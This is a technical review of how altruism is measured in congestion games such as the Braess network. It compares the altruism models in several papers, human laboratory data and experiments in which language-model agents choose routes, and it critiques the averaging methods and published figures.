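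Hoefer and Skopalik (2008), in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games*, give a player's own cost the weight $1-\beta$ and the total cost the weight $\beta$. The player's own cost then has a combined weight of 1 and everyone else's cost has a weight of $\beta$, so $w = \beta$. The parameter in Chen and colleagues' model is already $w$.

Caragiannis and colleagues (2010) model an altruist who puts a weight of $1-\xi$ on their own cost and $\xi$ on the sum of the other players' costs, which gives $w = \xi/(1-\xi)$. Full altruism here is $\xi = 0.5$, where the player weights everyone's cost equally. Above 0.5, the player gives any other player's cost more weight than their own.

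Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add $\alpha$ times the total payoff of all players to each player's own payoff. A player's own payoff then has weight $1+\alpha$ and each other player's has weight $\alpha$, so $w = \alpha/(1+\alpha)$. As $\alpha$ grows, $w$ approaches 1 but never reaches it.

The model in Chen and Kempe (2008) needs the most care. As Apt and Schäfer describe it, a player puts weight $1-\beta$ on their own cost and $\beta/n$ on the total cost of all $n$ players. This is the same as putting weight $\beta$ on the average cost, so the weight on any one other player's cost shrinks as the group grows. A $\beta$ of 0.5 corresponds to $w = 0.33$ with two players but only 0.05 with 18.

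| Model | What the player minimises | Altruism weight | Value that gives $w = 0.25$ with 18 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoefer and Skopalik | $(1-\beta)\cdot$ own $+\;\beta\cdot$ total | $\beta$ | 0.25 |
| Caragiannis and colleagues | $(1-\xi)\cdot$ own $+\;\xi\cdot$ others' total | $\xi/(1-\xi)$ | 0.20 |
| Apt and Schäfer | own $+\;\alpha\cdot$ total | $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | 0.33 |
| Chen and Kempe | $(1-\beta)\cdot$ own $+\;(\beta/n)\cdot$ total | $\beta/(n(1-\beta)+\beta)$ | 0.86 |

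#### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer use their $\alpha$ to describe games instead of players. The selfishness level of a game is the smallest $\alpha$ at which some system optimum becomes a pure Nash equilibrium. To calculate it, they consider each player who could gain by deviating from an optimum and divide that gain by the loss to the group. They take the largest of these ratios at each optimum, and the selfishness level is the smallest of those maximums.

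In one optimum of the 18-player Braess network, four agents take the bridge route and each congestible link carries 11 agents. An agent on an outer route pays 320 and could pay 230 by switching to the bridge route, which would save the agent 90 but raise the group's total by 20. The ratio of the saving to the increase is 4.5, which corresponds to $w = 4.5/5.5 \approx 0.82$, the value at which this optimum first appears in the table above. The optima with only 10 agents on some congestible link are less stable, because an agent can join that link and save 100 without raising the total.

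A game with a selfishness level of zero can't measure altruism, at least among agents who can settle into fixed roles. The two identical roads, the minority game and the ten-agent El Farol game all have a level of zero. Apt and Schäfer prove that the selfishness level is unrelated to the price of anarchy.

In their $n$-player version of the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating costs a player $c$ and gives $b$ to each of the others, and the selfishness level is $c/(b(n-1)-c)$. This corresponds to an altruism weight of $w = c/(b(n-1))$ no matter how many others cooperate, so a choice in that game shows only whether the player's weight is above or below one fixed threshold. The Braess network has a different threshold at each level of traffic, from 0.18 to above 1, so it can distinguish degrees of altruism if the agents anticipate the traffic correctly.

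### Altruism that makes congestion worse

Reading a low total cost as altruism assumes that caring more about others leads to less congestion. In some congestion games it doesn't. For games with finitely many players, linear costs and the same altruism weight for everyone, Caragiannis and colleagues showed that the price of anarchy is

$$\frac{5 + 4w}{2 + w},$$

a result that Chen and colleagues restate in this form and extend to groups with different weights. It rises from 2.5 for selfish players to 3 for full altruists.

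*Internalization of Social Cost in Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2021) gives an example with two players and four resources. Each player uses either resource 1 alone or any two of the other three. With $t$ users, resource 1 costs each user $t+9$, resource 2 costs $t+2.5$, and resources 3 and 4 each cost $2t+1$. At the optimum, both players use resource 2, and one adds resource 3 while the other adds resource 4. Each player's cost is then 7.5, for a total of 15. Selfish players reach this outcome on their own.

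Now suppose that one player is on resource 1, at a cost of 10, and the other is on resources 3 and 4, at a cost of 6. Switching to resources 2 and 3 would reduce the first player's cost to 8.5 but raise the other player's by 2, so a first player with a weight of at least 0.75 stays put. The total cost remains 16, because reaching 15 would require both players to move. Altruism has made a bad outcome stable, because the altruistic player does not make the switch that would eventually have helped both.

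*Bridging the Gap Between Central and Local Decision-Making* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the remaining inefficiency to players deciding individually. In games with linear costs, no objective given to such players can guarantee a price of anarchy below about 2.01. If full altruists can change their routes in groups, the guarantee improves as the groups get larger.

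The price of anarchy is a worst case over many games, so its rise doesn't mean that altruism raises costs in a typical game. Chen and colleagues find that the total cost of the best equilibrium is at most $2/(1+w)$ times the optimum, a bound that improves with altruism. In their games with infinitely many players, the worst case also improves with altruism when everyone has the same weight. Milchtaich proves that in some networks, including the Braess network, the total cost at equilibrium can't rise as a common weight increases from 0 to 1, provided that each extra user adds at least as much to the total as the one before. In the 18-player game, therefore, raising the weight shared by all the agents never makes the equilibrium worse, and a weight of 1 always leads to the optimum.

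#### Mixed groups

These guarantees assume that everyone is equally altruistic. *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020) studies very large populations in which some travellers are full altruists and the rest are selfish. For linear costs on series-parallel networks, which are built by joining roads end to end or side by side, Brown finds that the altruists can raise the total cost to as much as 1.5 times the all-selfish level. That exceeds 4/3, the highest possible ratio of the all-selfish cost to the optimal cost. The possible harm is greatest when half the traffic is altruistic and falls to zero as the population becomes uniform.

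Three parallel roads are enough to produce this result. Half the traffic can choose between a slow road with a fixed travel time of 2 and a middle road with a travel time of $2x$, where $x$ is the share of all traffic on it. The other half can choose between the middle road and a private road with a fixed travel time of 1. If everyone is selfish, the first half takes the middle road, the second half takes the private road, and everyone's travel time is 1. If the first half is fully altruistic, it also counts the delay it imposes, which raises the middle road's total to 2, the same as the slow road. If it then moves to the slow road to make room, the selfish half can switch to the middle road, where its travel time is still 1. The altruists have then doubled their own travel time without helping anyone, and the average has risen to 1.5.

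The example depends on the two halves having different roads to choose from. Brown notes that on parallel roads open to everyone, adding altruists never makes the total worse than with selfish traffic alone. In *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, Hill and Brown (2024) look for the conditions that guarantee altruists help on series-parallel networks, a wider class.

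The Braess network isn't series-parallel, but the 18-player version still avoids the problem because its selfish agents take the bridge route whatever the others do. They never switch routes to fill the space altruists leave. Full altruists in a mixed group leave a congestible link only when doing so lowers the total.

There may also be no stable outcome from which to infer an altruism weight. Hoefer and Skopalik give an example with one full altruist, three selfish players and two identical resources. Each resource costs 4 per user with one user, 8 with two, 9 with three and 11 with four. With two players on each resource, the total cost is 32. The altruist switches resources to lower the total to 31, leaving three players on one resource and one on the other. A selfish player on the fuller resource then switches to reduce their own cost from 9 to 8, which restores the even split, and the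 cycle repeats. When costs are linear, players who keep switching to options they prefer always reach a stable outcome.

### A few strong altruists or many weak ones

Even if we know the equilibrium, we can't tell how altruism is distributed among the travellers. On Pigou's two roads, 80 per cent of the traffic takes the congestible road if everyone has a weight of 0.25, or if 20 per cent of the travellers are full altruists and the rest are entirely selfish. Both populations close 64 per cent of the gap. The weight of 0.25 is best understood as a threshold, which need not be the average weight. Everyone on the congestible road has a weight of 0.25 or less, and everyone on the fixed road has a weight of 0.25 or more.

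The most extreme case is a population that is half fully altruistic and half selfish. The altruists take the fixed road and the selfish travellers take the other, so the group closes the entire gap between the selfish outcome and the optimum even though half of its members are selfish.

Hoefer and Skopalik ask how many full altruists a group needs before some optimum becomes an equilibrium. The ten-player version of Pigou's game with a fixed cost of 10.5 needs five. In the 18-player Braess network, at most four agents can use the bridge route at the optimum, and any selfish agent on an outer route would switch to it, so the group needs 14 full altruists. Near-perfect scores therefore indicate more widespread altruism on the Braess network than on Pigou's roads, as long as the agents choose deliberately and not at random.

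Lower scores are ambiguous. If 14 agents take the bridge route and two take each outer route, all 18 may have a weight of about 0.3, or four may be full altruists among 14 selfish agents. Seeing different agents on the outer routes in different rounds would rule out a fixed group of four altruists. But if the same four take them every time, agents with identical weights could still have settled into fixed roles. Replacing those four with fresh copies of the bridge users would be more informative, because selfish copies would have no reason to take over the outer routes.

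### Calculating cost round by round

Both scores can be badly wrong if the experimenter averages traffic over all rounds before calculating the cost. Suppose all 18 agents take one outer route of the Braess network in odd rounds and the other in even rounds. On average, nine agents are on each outer route and none are on the bridge. The cost of that average traffic is 5,400, which would close 96 per cent of the gap and suggest a weight above 1.22.

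In fact, every agent incurs a cost of 180 on the congestible link and 210 on the fixed-cost link in every round. The total cost per round is 7,020, and the true share of the gap closed is −48 per cent. The agents have done much worse than selfish ones would have, but the averages make them look highly altruistic.

The error arises because the total cost of a congestible link depends on the square of the number of users. Crowded rounds add more than empty rounds save. For this network,

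$$\text{average total} = \text{total at the average traffic} + 10\,(V_1 + V_2),$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the numbers of users on the two congestible links. The correct procedure is to calculate the total for each round and then average the totals. The share of the gap closed can be worked out before or after that last step with the same result, since its other two terms are constants.

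The cost of each round also has to be calculated from the number of agents on every link, not just the number on the bridge route. With four agents on the bridge route and seven on each outer route, the total cost is the optimal 5,360. If the other 14 all take the same outer route, just as many agents have given up the bridge, but the total is 6,340 and the share of the gap closed is 12.5 per cent.

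## Language-model agents in a Braess network

People played the 18-player Braess network in a laboratory long before Goodyear and colleagues tested a language model on it. Both experiments used the same link costs, so the same two measures, the share of the gap closed and the altruism weight, apply to both people and language-model agents.

### People on the same network

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports that paid players in the human experiment moved to the equilibrium routes after the network gained extra links, even though their earnings fell sharply.

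*Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the design from an earlier version of the study. Six groups of 18 students in the United States played 40 rounds with the bridge and 40 without it, with half of the groups playing in each order. After every round, each student saw how many people had taken each route and their own points for the round. At the selfish equilibrium, a student earned 120 points per round without the bridge and 60 with it. By round 40, all the students were taking the bridge route anyway.

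Over all rounds, an average of 14.82 of the 18 students took the bridge route, 1.72 took one outer route and 1.47 took the other. At that average traffic, the total cost is about 6,050, which is 38 per cent of the way from the selfish equilibrium to the system optimum. If every student who took an outer route did so for the sake of the others, the implied altruism weight is between 0.22 and 0.30.

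Both scores are probably too high. Calculating the cost from average traffic leaves out the extra cost of crowded rounds. *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2010) reports that traffic in this experiment varied from round to round and steadied only very slowly. The average also includes the early rounds, when students were still learning. In round 40, with all 18 students on the bridge route, the implied weight is below 0.18.

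Aoki and colleagues repeated the experiment with 144 students in Japan and published payoffs that do reflect the crowded rounds. The students started each round with 400 points and would have kept 40 at the selfish equilibrium and about 102 at the optimum. The control groups kept 46.5 on average, closing only 10 per cent of the gap between the two. The other groups had paid towards the bridge, been told that it was there because of their own votes, or both. They closed between 12 and 31 per cent of the gap.

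A group of 20 gives a more sensitive test, because a congestible link with 20 users costs 200, only 10 less than the fixed-cost link. A player who leaves gives up 10 points and saves the other 19 players a total of 190, so anyone with an altruism weight above about 0.05 should leave. Aoki and colleagues describe an experiment that Rapoport, Mak and Zwick published in 2006, in which 12 groups of 20 students in Hong Kong played this game. All the groups converged on the bridge route. Either the students gave strangers' costs almost no weight, or they did not notice how little they would have had to give up to help.

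Gisches and Rapoport take the first view, at least for groups of this size. In two-person experiments such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people often depart from equilibrium, which they attribute to altruism, reciprocity and punishment. They think these have no effect on route choice when there are many players.

### Eight ways to write the history

Goodyear and colleagues' GPT-4o agents also played in groups of 18 for 40 rounds. The students had played both networks in succession, but each group of agents played only one, which kept down the cost of calling the model.

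The eight records of past rounds varied in three ways. Each was a full transcript or a summary, gave payoffs or regrets, and showed everyone's choices or only the agent's own. The transcripts also included the agent's earlier replies. Every prompt included the cost of each link, so an agent with any of the eight records could have worked out that the bridge route had the lowest cost.

In Goodyear and colleagues' game, the bridge route is strictly dominant, which means that it is always better than the other routes. An agent on an outer route would save at least 30 points by switching to it, whatever the other agents do. The paper calls the bridge route "weakly dominant", which would mean only that it is never worse than another route and is sometimes better.

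The number of agents on the bridge route nevertheless ranged from fewer than five to nearly all of them.

| Record or comparison group | Average on the bridge route, out of 18 | Average on each outer route |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 4.74 | 6.38 and 6.88 |
| Transcript, payoffs, own choices | 8.25 | 4.50 and 5.25 |
| Transcript, regrets, everyone's choices | 9.90 | 3.94 and 4.16 |
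| Transcript, regrets, own choices | 17.52 | 0.33 and 0.57 |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 10.88 | 3.47 and 3.65 |
| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 15.90 | 1.07 and 1.02 |
| Summary, regrets, everyone's choices | 17.36 | 0.24 and 0.39 |
| Summary, regrets, own choices | 17.71 | 0.11 and 0.17 |
| People (Rapoport and colleagues) | 14.82 | 1.72 and 1.47 |
| EXP3, a learning algorithm | 13.81 | 2.11 and 2.08 |
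| Multiplicative weights, a learning algorithm | 13.87 | 2.08 and 2.05 |
| Selfish equilibrium | 18 | 0 and 0 |

(The published averages for a transcript with regrets and the agent's own choices add up to 18.42, so at least one of them is wrong. If the error is in the bridge route, the correct figure there is 17.10.)

Each of the three changes moved agents onto the bridge route, whatever the other two settings were. Replacing payoffs with regrets added 1.81 to 9.27 agents, replacing the transcript with a summary added 0.19 to 7.65, and hiding the other agents' choices added 0.35 to 7.62. The increases were smallest when nearly all agents were already on the bridge route. The three changes together moved about 13 agents, four times the difference between the human average and the equilibrium.

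The record also affected how play changed over time. Goodyear and colleagues measured whether each group moved steadily closer to equilibrium over the rounds. Agents with summaries did so on both networks, while agents with transcripts showed little or no such trend on the two-route network. Agents also changed routes less often when they could see only their own past choices.

#### Which record matches the human experiment?

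The comparison with people depends on which record of play the agents are given. The students saw payoffs and everyone's choices. When agents had the same information, on average 4.74 of them took the bridge route if it came as a transcript and 10.88 if it came as a summary. In both cases they look more considerate than the students. With a summary of regrets, the same model looks more selfish than the students. A summary of payoffs and the agent's own choices brings the result closest to the human average, but the students saw different information.

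According to the instructions, which were taken from the human experiment, the agent will learn its payoff and the number of drivers on every route after each round. This adds a small complication, because six of the eight records leave out one or both.

People seem much less sensitive to this kind of change. Gisches and Rapoport tested it on a larger Braess network, with four original routes and two free links that create two new ones. At the selfish equilibrium, all 18 players take the new routes. Five groups of students saw everyone's choices and payoffs after each round, while another five saw only their own payoff and the number of people on their own route. Over 60 rounds, an average of 14.0 students took the new routes in the groups with full feedback and 13.1 in the groups with limited feedback.

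Only one of the six routes showed a statistically significant difference, although the tests could have missed a modest effect with five groups in each condition. The small difference that did appear was also in the opposite direction from the language model's: students who saw less approached equilibrium more slowly, while agents that saw less came closer to it.

### Crowds that switch together

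When agents were given a transcript of payoffs and everyone's choices, their average traffic looked almost ideal. The optimum has two to four agents on the bridge route. This group averaged 4.74, and the rest split nearly equally between the outer routes. If every round had matched the average, the total cost would have been 5,371, closing 99 per cent of the gap. The implied altruism weight would be between 0.76 and 0.93, close to a full altruist's.

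Individual rounds differed widely from the average. Beside each average, the paper prints a measure of spread, which for this record is 6.59 and 6.88 on the outer routes. About 13 agents were off the bridge route in a typical round, and a spread of that size is roughly what would result if all 13 took one outer route in some rounds and the other outer route in the rest.

Goodyear and colleagues label these numbers as standard errors, which would describe the uncertainty in the average over repeated runs of the game, but many of them are too large for that. A standard error over three or more runs cannot exceed 6 when the count lies between 0 and 18, yet all four transcript records on the two-route network have values between 6.7 and 8.0. The paper mentions at least three runs for one of these records. The numbers make more sense as the spread from round to round. With a transcript on the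 two-route network, only about 15 per cent of the agents were on the emptier route, so a typical round was 6.3 agents away from an even split.

Either way, the spread shows how much the cost at average traffic understates the agents' average cost. The number of users on each congestible link is 18 minus the number on the outer route that avoids it, so the two numbers have the same variance. Adding ten times the sum of the two links' variances to the cost at average traffic gives the corrected total. If the published numbers are standard errors, the actual variances are larger and the corrected scores below are too favorable to the agents.

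| Record | Share of the gap closed, from average traffic | Share after correcting for the spread |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript, payoffs, everyone's choices | 99% | 18% |
| Transcript, payoffs, own choices | 88% | 56% |
| Transcript, regrets, everyone's choices | 79% | 49% |
| Transcript, regrets, own choices | 12% | 11% |
| Summary, payoffs, everyone's choices | 73% | 66% |
| Summary, payoffs, own choices | 26% | 21% |
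| Summary, regrets, everyone's choices | 8% | 6% |
| Summary, regrets, own choices | 4% | 3% |

The group that appeared most altruistic drops from first to fifth. Goodyear and colleagues say that payoffs on this network were generally lower with summaries than with transcripts, and the corrected scores match this in three of the four pairs. The exception is the pair with payoffs and everyone's choices, where the transcript group swung so widely that it lost most of the benefit of staying off the bridge route.

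In a round with 13 agents on one outer route and five on the bridge route, all 18 use the same congestible link. The 13 each pay 180 for that link and 210 for the fixed-cost link. Their total of 390 is more than the 360 each would have paid if everyone had been selfish. The other five each pay only 230.

The group gained little from this compared with what the agents gave up. Each of the 13 could have saved 150 points by taking the bridge route instead. Regret across all 18 agents, estimated from the published averages and spreads, was about 114 points per agent per round, while the group saved only about 11 points per agent relative to the selfish level. At the optimum, agents give up 70 points each on average and the group saves 62 per agent. With summaries, Goodyear and colleagues found regret close to zero on this network.

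#### How the swings arise

The 18 agents are copies of one model, and with this record they all see the same table of past traffic. If the last round had 13 agents on one outer route and none on the other, the empty route looks attractive to all of them. They move together and crowd it, and the next table makes the route they left look attractive. Records of each agent's own choices differ, so the agents are less likely to all switch at once.

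A note in the paper fits this account. It describes one agent's reasoning in the last round of one run, with a transcript of payoffs and everyone's choices. The agent avoided the routes that begin with the congested link from O to L. It inferred that the route through R would be less crowded because nobody had been on it.

Agents have nothing to sacrifice in the two-route network, yet agents with transcripts swung from one route to the other there as well. Regret on that network was four to five times lower when agents had summaries instead. Altruism therefore isn't needed to explain the swings, and the same habit of choosing or avoiding the route most agents took in the last round would also keep agents off the bridge route.

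### Would an altruist choose these routes?

Suppose again that 13 agents are on the outer route through L and five are on the bridge route. If an agent on the outer route switched to the bridge route, it would be 150 points better off, and the five agents already there would each be 10 points worse off. It would need an altruism weight above 3 to stay put for their sake, so even a full altruist, with a weight of 1, would switch.

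The agents couldn't see the current round's traffic when they chose, so they may have wanted to help the others but predicted the traffic wrongly. An agent that expected this traffic to repeat itself would expect a cost of 270 points on the empty route through R and 240 on the bridge route. By taking the empty route, it would give up 30 points and save each of the 17 others on the crowded link 10 points. That is worthwhile for any agent that gives another agent's points more than 0.18 times the weight of its own.

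But the same model refused the same trade-off when the record was a summary of regrets and everyone's choices, which weakens this defence. On average, 17.36 of those agents stayed on the bridge route, although they could see that nearly everyone else was there too. By leaving, an agent would again have lost 30 points and saved 17 others 10 points each. Only a weight of almost exactly 0.18 would fit both results. That would be weak altruism, whereas an average of 4.74 suggests near-complete altruism.

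Goodyear and colleagues summarise one agent's last-round reasoning for each of the eight records, and none of the summaries mentions concern for other drivers either. Agents shown regrets pointed out that the bridge route had always left them with zero regret. Those shown payoffs tried to guess where others would go or looked for the route that had given them the highest payoff. This is weak evidence, because there are only eight short summaries, written by the researchers, and a model's written reasoning may not be what determined its choice. But an altruistic explanation would be easier to believe if at least one agent had given the other drivers' costs as a reason.

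#### The strongest case for altruism

The result for agents given a summary of payoffs and everyone's choices is harder to dismiss, because these agents lowered one another's travel costs fairly steadily. About seven agents stayed off the bridge route, the spread on the outer routes was only about 2, and the group closed roughly 66 per cent of the gap even after the correction.

The agent's reported reasoning in this record is self-interested, though. The agent considered that the bridge route might become too crowded if everyone else reasoned the same way, and it looked for a route that balanced a decent payoff against that risk. It was wrong about the network, since the bridge route gives the agent the highest payoff even when everyone takes it.

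The effect of regrets also suggests that agents avoided the bridge route by mistake. When the researchers replaced payoffs with regrets in this summary, the number of agents on the bridge route rose from 10.88 to 17.36. An agent shown payoffs has to calculate how many points it would have earned on the other routes. Regrets already include that comparison, and they are always zero on the bridge route and at least 30 on the others. If the agents had been knowingly giving up those points to help others, they would have learned nothing new from the regrets and would have had no reason to stop.

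Another possibility is that showing agents their regret after every round may encourage them to think about their own losses, since regret measures what the agent itself could have gained. The experiment doesn't separate this effect from that of better information. A record that also showed how much the other agents lost from each choice might separate the two.

The results with 17 or more agents on the bridge route don't measure selfishness either, because every agent was instructed in its prompt to maximise its own payoff.

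### Learning algorithms that care only about themselves

Goodyear and colleagues also ran two standard learning algorithms on the network, 50 times each. With multiplicative weights, an agent keeps a weight for each route and picks routes with probabilities proportional to the weights. After each round, it reduces each weight according to the cost the route would have had in that round. EXP3 is similar but learns only from the route the agent took. Neither algorithm takes other agents' costs into account.

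The algorithms averaged 13.87 and 13.81 agents on the bridge route, compared with 14.82 for the students. At the average traffic, both close about 48 per cent of the gap. Both algorithms are purely selfish, so an experimenter who read this result as altruism would wrongly conclude that they cared more about others than the students did.

The multiplicative-weights average reflects the time the agents take to learn. They start with equal weights, so about six take each route in the first round. Applying the update rule with the published settings and average traffic puts 11 or 12 agents on the bridge route by round 10 and about 17 by round 40. The resulting average over all 40 rounds is close to the reported 13.87, although the agents end up near the selfish equilibrium. The human average also includes rounds in which players were still learning. A score from the last few rounds would better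 show what players want once they know the game, provided they have stopped learning by then.

The EXP3 result is less reliable. The paper gives an exploration rate of 0.75, which in the standard version of the algorithm means that an agent picks a route uniformly at random three quarters of the time. With three routes, each agent could take the bridge route at most half the time, so the average could be no more than nine agents out of 18. The reported average of 13.81 must come from a different version or setting.

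Agents with a summary of regrets and their own choices were closer to equilibrium on this network than either algorithm, whether Goodyear and colleagues looked at routes, payoffs, regret or the number of switches. The language model was therefore capable of finding the selfish equilibrium quickly, and the record determined whether it did. (The commuters that Michailidis and colleagues simulate are selfish learners on a Braess network too, with two starting points instead of one.)

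### Newer models

All these results come from one model, GPT-4o. Goodyear and colleagues suggested repeating the experiment with models trained to reason at length before answering, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 or DeepSeek's R1, but noted that this would cost considerably more. Such a model might work out from the cost formulas alone that the bridge route always has the lowest cost. If it did, the record would matter less, and a decision to take an outer route anyway would be better evidence of concern for others.

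As of October 2026, no published Braess-network experiment appears to have tested a language model released that year. The sensitivity to the record may well persist in these newer models, since it also appears outside routing. *State Design Matters*, a 2026 paper on tasks that require a series of decisions, varies how the situation is presented to a model without changing the model. Summaries of earlier events improved performance there too, which the paper attributes to less noise.

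*Reproducing human biases in route choice using large language models* (July 2026), a study of OpenAI's GPT-5, does not fill the gap. In one scenario, 3,000 simulated commuters choose among three routes that each take 30 minutes on average but differ in how widely the times vary. The travel-time probabilities are fixed in advance, so a commuter's choice delays nobody else. The scenario therefore tests how the model handles risk and gives it no opportunity for altruism.

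## Language-model agents on ordinary road networks

If all 18 players in the Braess network were fully considerate, their total cost would be about 17 per cent lower than at the selfish equilibrium. On the two-road networks that researchers have usually given to language-model agents, the saving would be under 1 per cent, and on some it would be zero. Most of these studies test whether agents commute like people, which doesn't require a network where individual interests conflict with the group's.

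### Forty agents who settle at equilibrium

Liu, Yang and Yin (2025), in *LLM-ABM for Transportation*, had 40 agents choose between two roads every day for 20 days. The travel time in minutes is $20 + 3f_1$ on the first road and $40 + f_2$ on the second, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of agents on each road. On day 1, all 40 agents took the first road, which is quicker when empty, and their trips took 140 minutes. After six days of adjustment, the split settled at 15 agents on the first road and 25 on the second. Both roads take 65 minutes at that split, so the agents had reached the selfish equilibrium.

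The system optimum has 12 or 13 agents on the first road and lowers total travel time from 2,600 minutes at equilibrium to 2,576, a saving of 0.9 per cent. On day 1 alone, the total was 3,000 minutes above equilibrium, or 125 times that saving, so the total over all 20 days would be almost useless as a measure of altruism.

The number of agents on each road is more informative, at least in principle. An agent who leaves the first road when 15 are on it loses one minute. The 14 who stay save three minutes each and the 25 on the other road lose one each, so the others gain 17 minutes in total. Any agent with an altruism weight above 1/17, or about 0.06, should therefore leave. But each agent's goal in the simulation was to minimise its own travel time, and it decided from its own travel history, which gave it little basis for calculating those 17 minutes. The steady count of 15 on the first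 road mainly shows that the agents pursued the goal the researchers gave them.

The prompt also made the agents reluctant to change their habits. This may be why, unlike the copies of GPT-4o that Goodyear and colleagues tested, they did not keep switching back and forth between roads. In a companion experiment on departure times, Liu and colleagues removed the reluctance, and the agents settled more slowly or not at all.

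### Sixteen travellers, compared with people

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Driven Day-to-Day Route Choice*, tested five older models on five pairs of roads and compared the results with laboratory data from people. Each simulation had 16 travellers and ran for 100 days. The last two columns below show how far the average daily total exceeded the total at the selfish equilibrium, calculated from the published means and standard deviations.

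| Travel times on roads 1 and 2 | Selfish equilibrium | System optimum | Saving at the optimum | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6+2f_1$ and $6+2f_2$ | 8 and 8 | 8 and 8 | 0 | +4% | +50% |
| $10+4f_1$ and $24+6f_2$ | 11 and 5 | 10 and 6 | 0.5% | +3% | +30% |
| $5+2f_1$ and $12+3f_2$ | 11 and 5 | 10 and 6 | 0.5% | +3% | +29% |
| $12+4f_1$ and $24+6f_2$ | 11 and 5 | 10 and 6 | 0.7% | +3% | +31% |
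| $6+2f_1$ and $12+3f_2$ | 11 and 5 | 10 and 6 | 0.7% | +4% | +33% |

On the four unequal pairs, only one traveller would move from road 1 to road 2 if everyone were perfectly considerate. People lost five to seven times as much from their day-to-day fluctuations as that move would save. GPT-4o did far worse because travellers with different profiles still tended to choose the same road, and they moved back and forth together.

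Average traffic is as misleading here as it was on the Braess network. On the third pair of roads, the larger of two Llama 3.1 models averaged 10.0 travellers on road 1, exactly the optimum, but its actual daily total was about 13 per cent above the selfish total.

The models also favoured road 1 when the two roads were identical. Eight travellers should take each road in that pair, but all five models averaged more than eight on road 1, and Yi-Medium averaged 10.4. Yi-Medium's excess of 2.4 travellers is more than twice the shift that full altruism would cause on the other four pairs.

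One of the explanations that Wang and colleagues print does mention other people. A Yi-Medium traveller, whose profile described it as agreeable, chose road 1 from a pair of identical roads. It suggested that an agreeable person might give up a little travel time for "a more harmonious outcome". The day before, road 1 had carried 11 travellers and road 2 only five. Despite the considerate motive, if that traffic had repeated, switching to road 2 would have saved the traveller 10 minutes and the other 15 a combined 10 minutes.

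### One agent for a whole population

Sun and Li (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling*, tried to stop such swings. They used DeepSeek-V3.1 and gave each group of similar travellers a single agent, which stores the share of the group that takes each route. In one version, the model revises the shares itself each day. In another, it only names the routes that should be used more, and a fixed formula shifts the shares by smaller amounts as the days pass.

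Sun and Li ran both versions for 50 days on three standard test networks, the largest with 76 links. When the model revised the shares itself, traffic kept oscillating in almost every case. With the fixed formula, traffic came close to the selfish equilibrium within about ten days. Sun and Li's explanation is that the model does not make smaller adjustments as it gains experience, so an outside rule has to reduce them. They measured distance from equilibrium as the share of total travel time that travellers would have saved if they had all been on the quickest routes, with that day's travel times unchanged. This measure is also above zero at the system optimum, so a value that stays above zero could come from either instability or altruism.

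With only one group of travellers, the design has a more basic problem as a test of altruism. The agent's shares make up all the traffic, so it bears every delay it causes. Even an agent that cared only about its own average travel time would have reason to aim for the system optimum.

#### Tolls

Sun and Li also applied the fixed-formula version to a highway with tolls. Road 1 is free and takes 45 minutes when empty. Road 2 costs 30 Hong Kong dollars and takes 30 minutes when empty. A road with $x$ drivers and capacity $v$ takes $1 + 0.15(x/v)^4$ times as long as an empty one. There are ten units of traffic, and each road has a capacity of eight.

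Without a toll, selfish drivers would all take Road 2 and need 41 minutes. Total travel time is lowest when 73 per cent of them take Road 2, which saves 11 per cent, a large enough gap to test for altruism. The agent put 69 per cent of drivers on Road 2, which closes about 99 per cent of that gap. But Road 2 had a toll, so drivers had a selfish reason to avoid it, and an experimenter who forgot about the toll would mistake the result for nearly perfect altruism.

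Including the toll requires an assumption about what a minute is worth. Sun and Li chose the value at which the selfish equilibrium matches the agent's choices, which is about 2.4 dollars a minute on the figures above, so the match is not evidence of selfishness. A full altruist who valued everyone's time at about 9 dollars a minute would choose the same split.

They then added Road 3, which costs 34 dollars and takes 37 minutes when empty. Hardly anyone used it, but its presence made Road 2 more popular:

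| Setting | Free road and Road 2, before | Free road, Road 2 and Road 3, after |
|---|---|---|
| A: as above | 31% and 69% | 24%, 74% and 2% |
| C: free road takes 40 minutes when empty | 45% and 55% | 32%, 66% and 1% |

In setting B, Road 2 has half the capacity, which makes Road 3 a serious alternative. The agent put 3 per cent of the traffic on the free road and split the rest almost equally between the toll roads, much as the fitted equilibrium predicts. Sun and Li compare the shifts in settings A and C to the decoy effect in consumer research, in which an inferior product makes a slightly better one look attractive.

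The decoy's effect could easily be mistaken for consideration for other drivers. In setting C, total travel time on the original two roads is lowest when 67 per cent of drivers take Road 2. Adding a third road, which about 1 per cent of drivers used, raised Road 2's share from 55 to 66 per cent, although the drivers' motives had not changed.

### One warning, fifty copies

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents choose between two identical roads. A road used by $n$ of $N$ commuters takes $20 + 80n/N$ minutes, so with an even split everyone's trip takes 60 minutes. That split is both the selfish equilibrium and the system optimum, as on Goodyear and colleagues' two identical routes.

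The agents were copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with reasoning switched off. Each prompt explained the roads and listed the agent's routes and travel times for the last five days, followed by a traffic broadcast. It described how much the agent disliked a slow commute but did not include an instruction to minimise its own travel time. It also included a request to consider how the other drivers might react to the same information.

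The researchers compared four broadcasts, with ten runs of 60 days for each. One was empty, one reported the previous day's travel time on both roads, and one gave a tip naming the less crowded road. The fourth gave the same tip but included a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch, which might congest that road.

| Broadcast | Average travel time | Share choosing the road that was emptier the day before | Share changing road each day |
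|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | 96% | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 minutes | 69% | 66% |
| Tip | 64 minutes | 54% | 71% |
| Tip and warning | 95 minutes | 4% | 7% |

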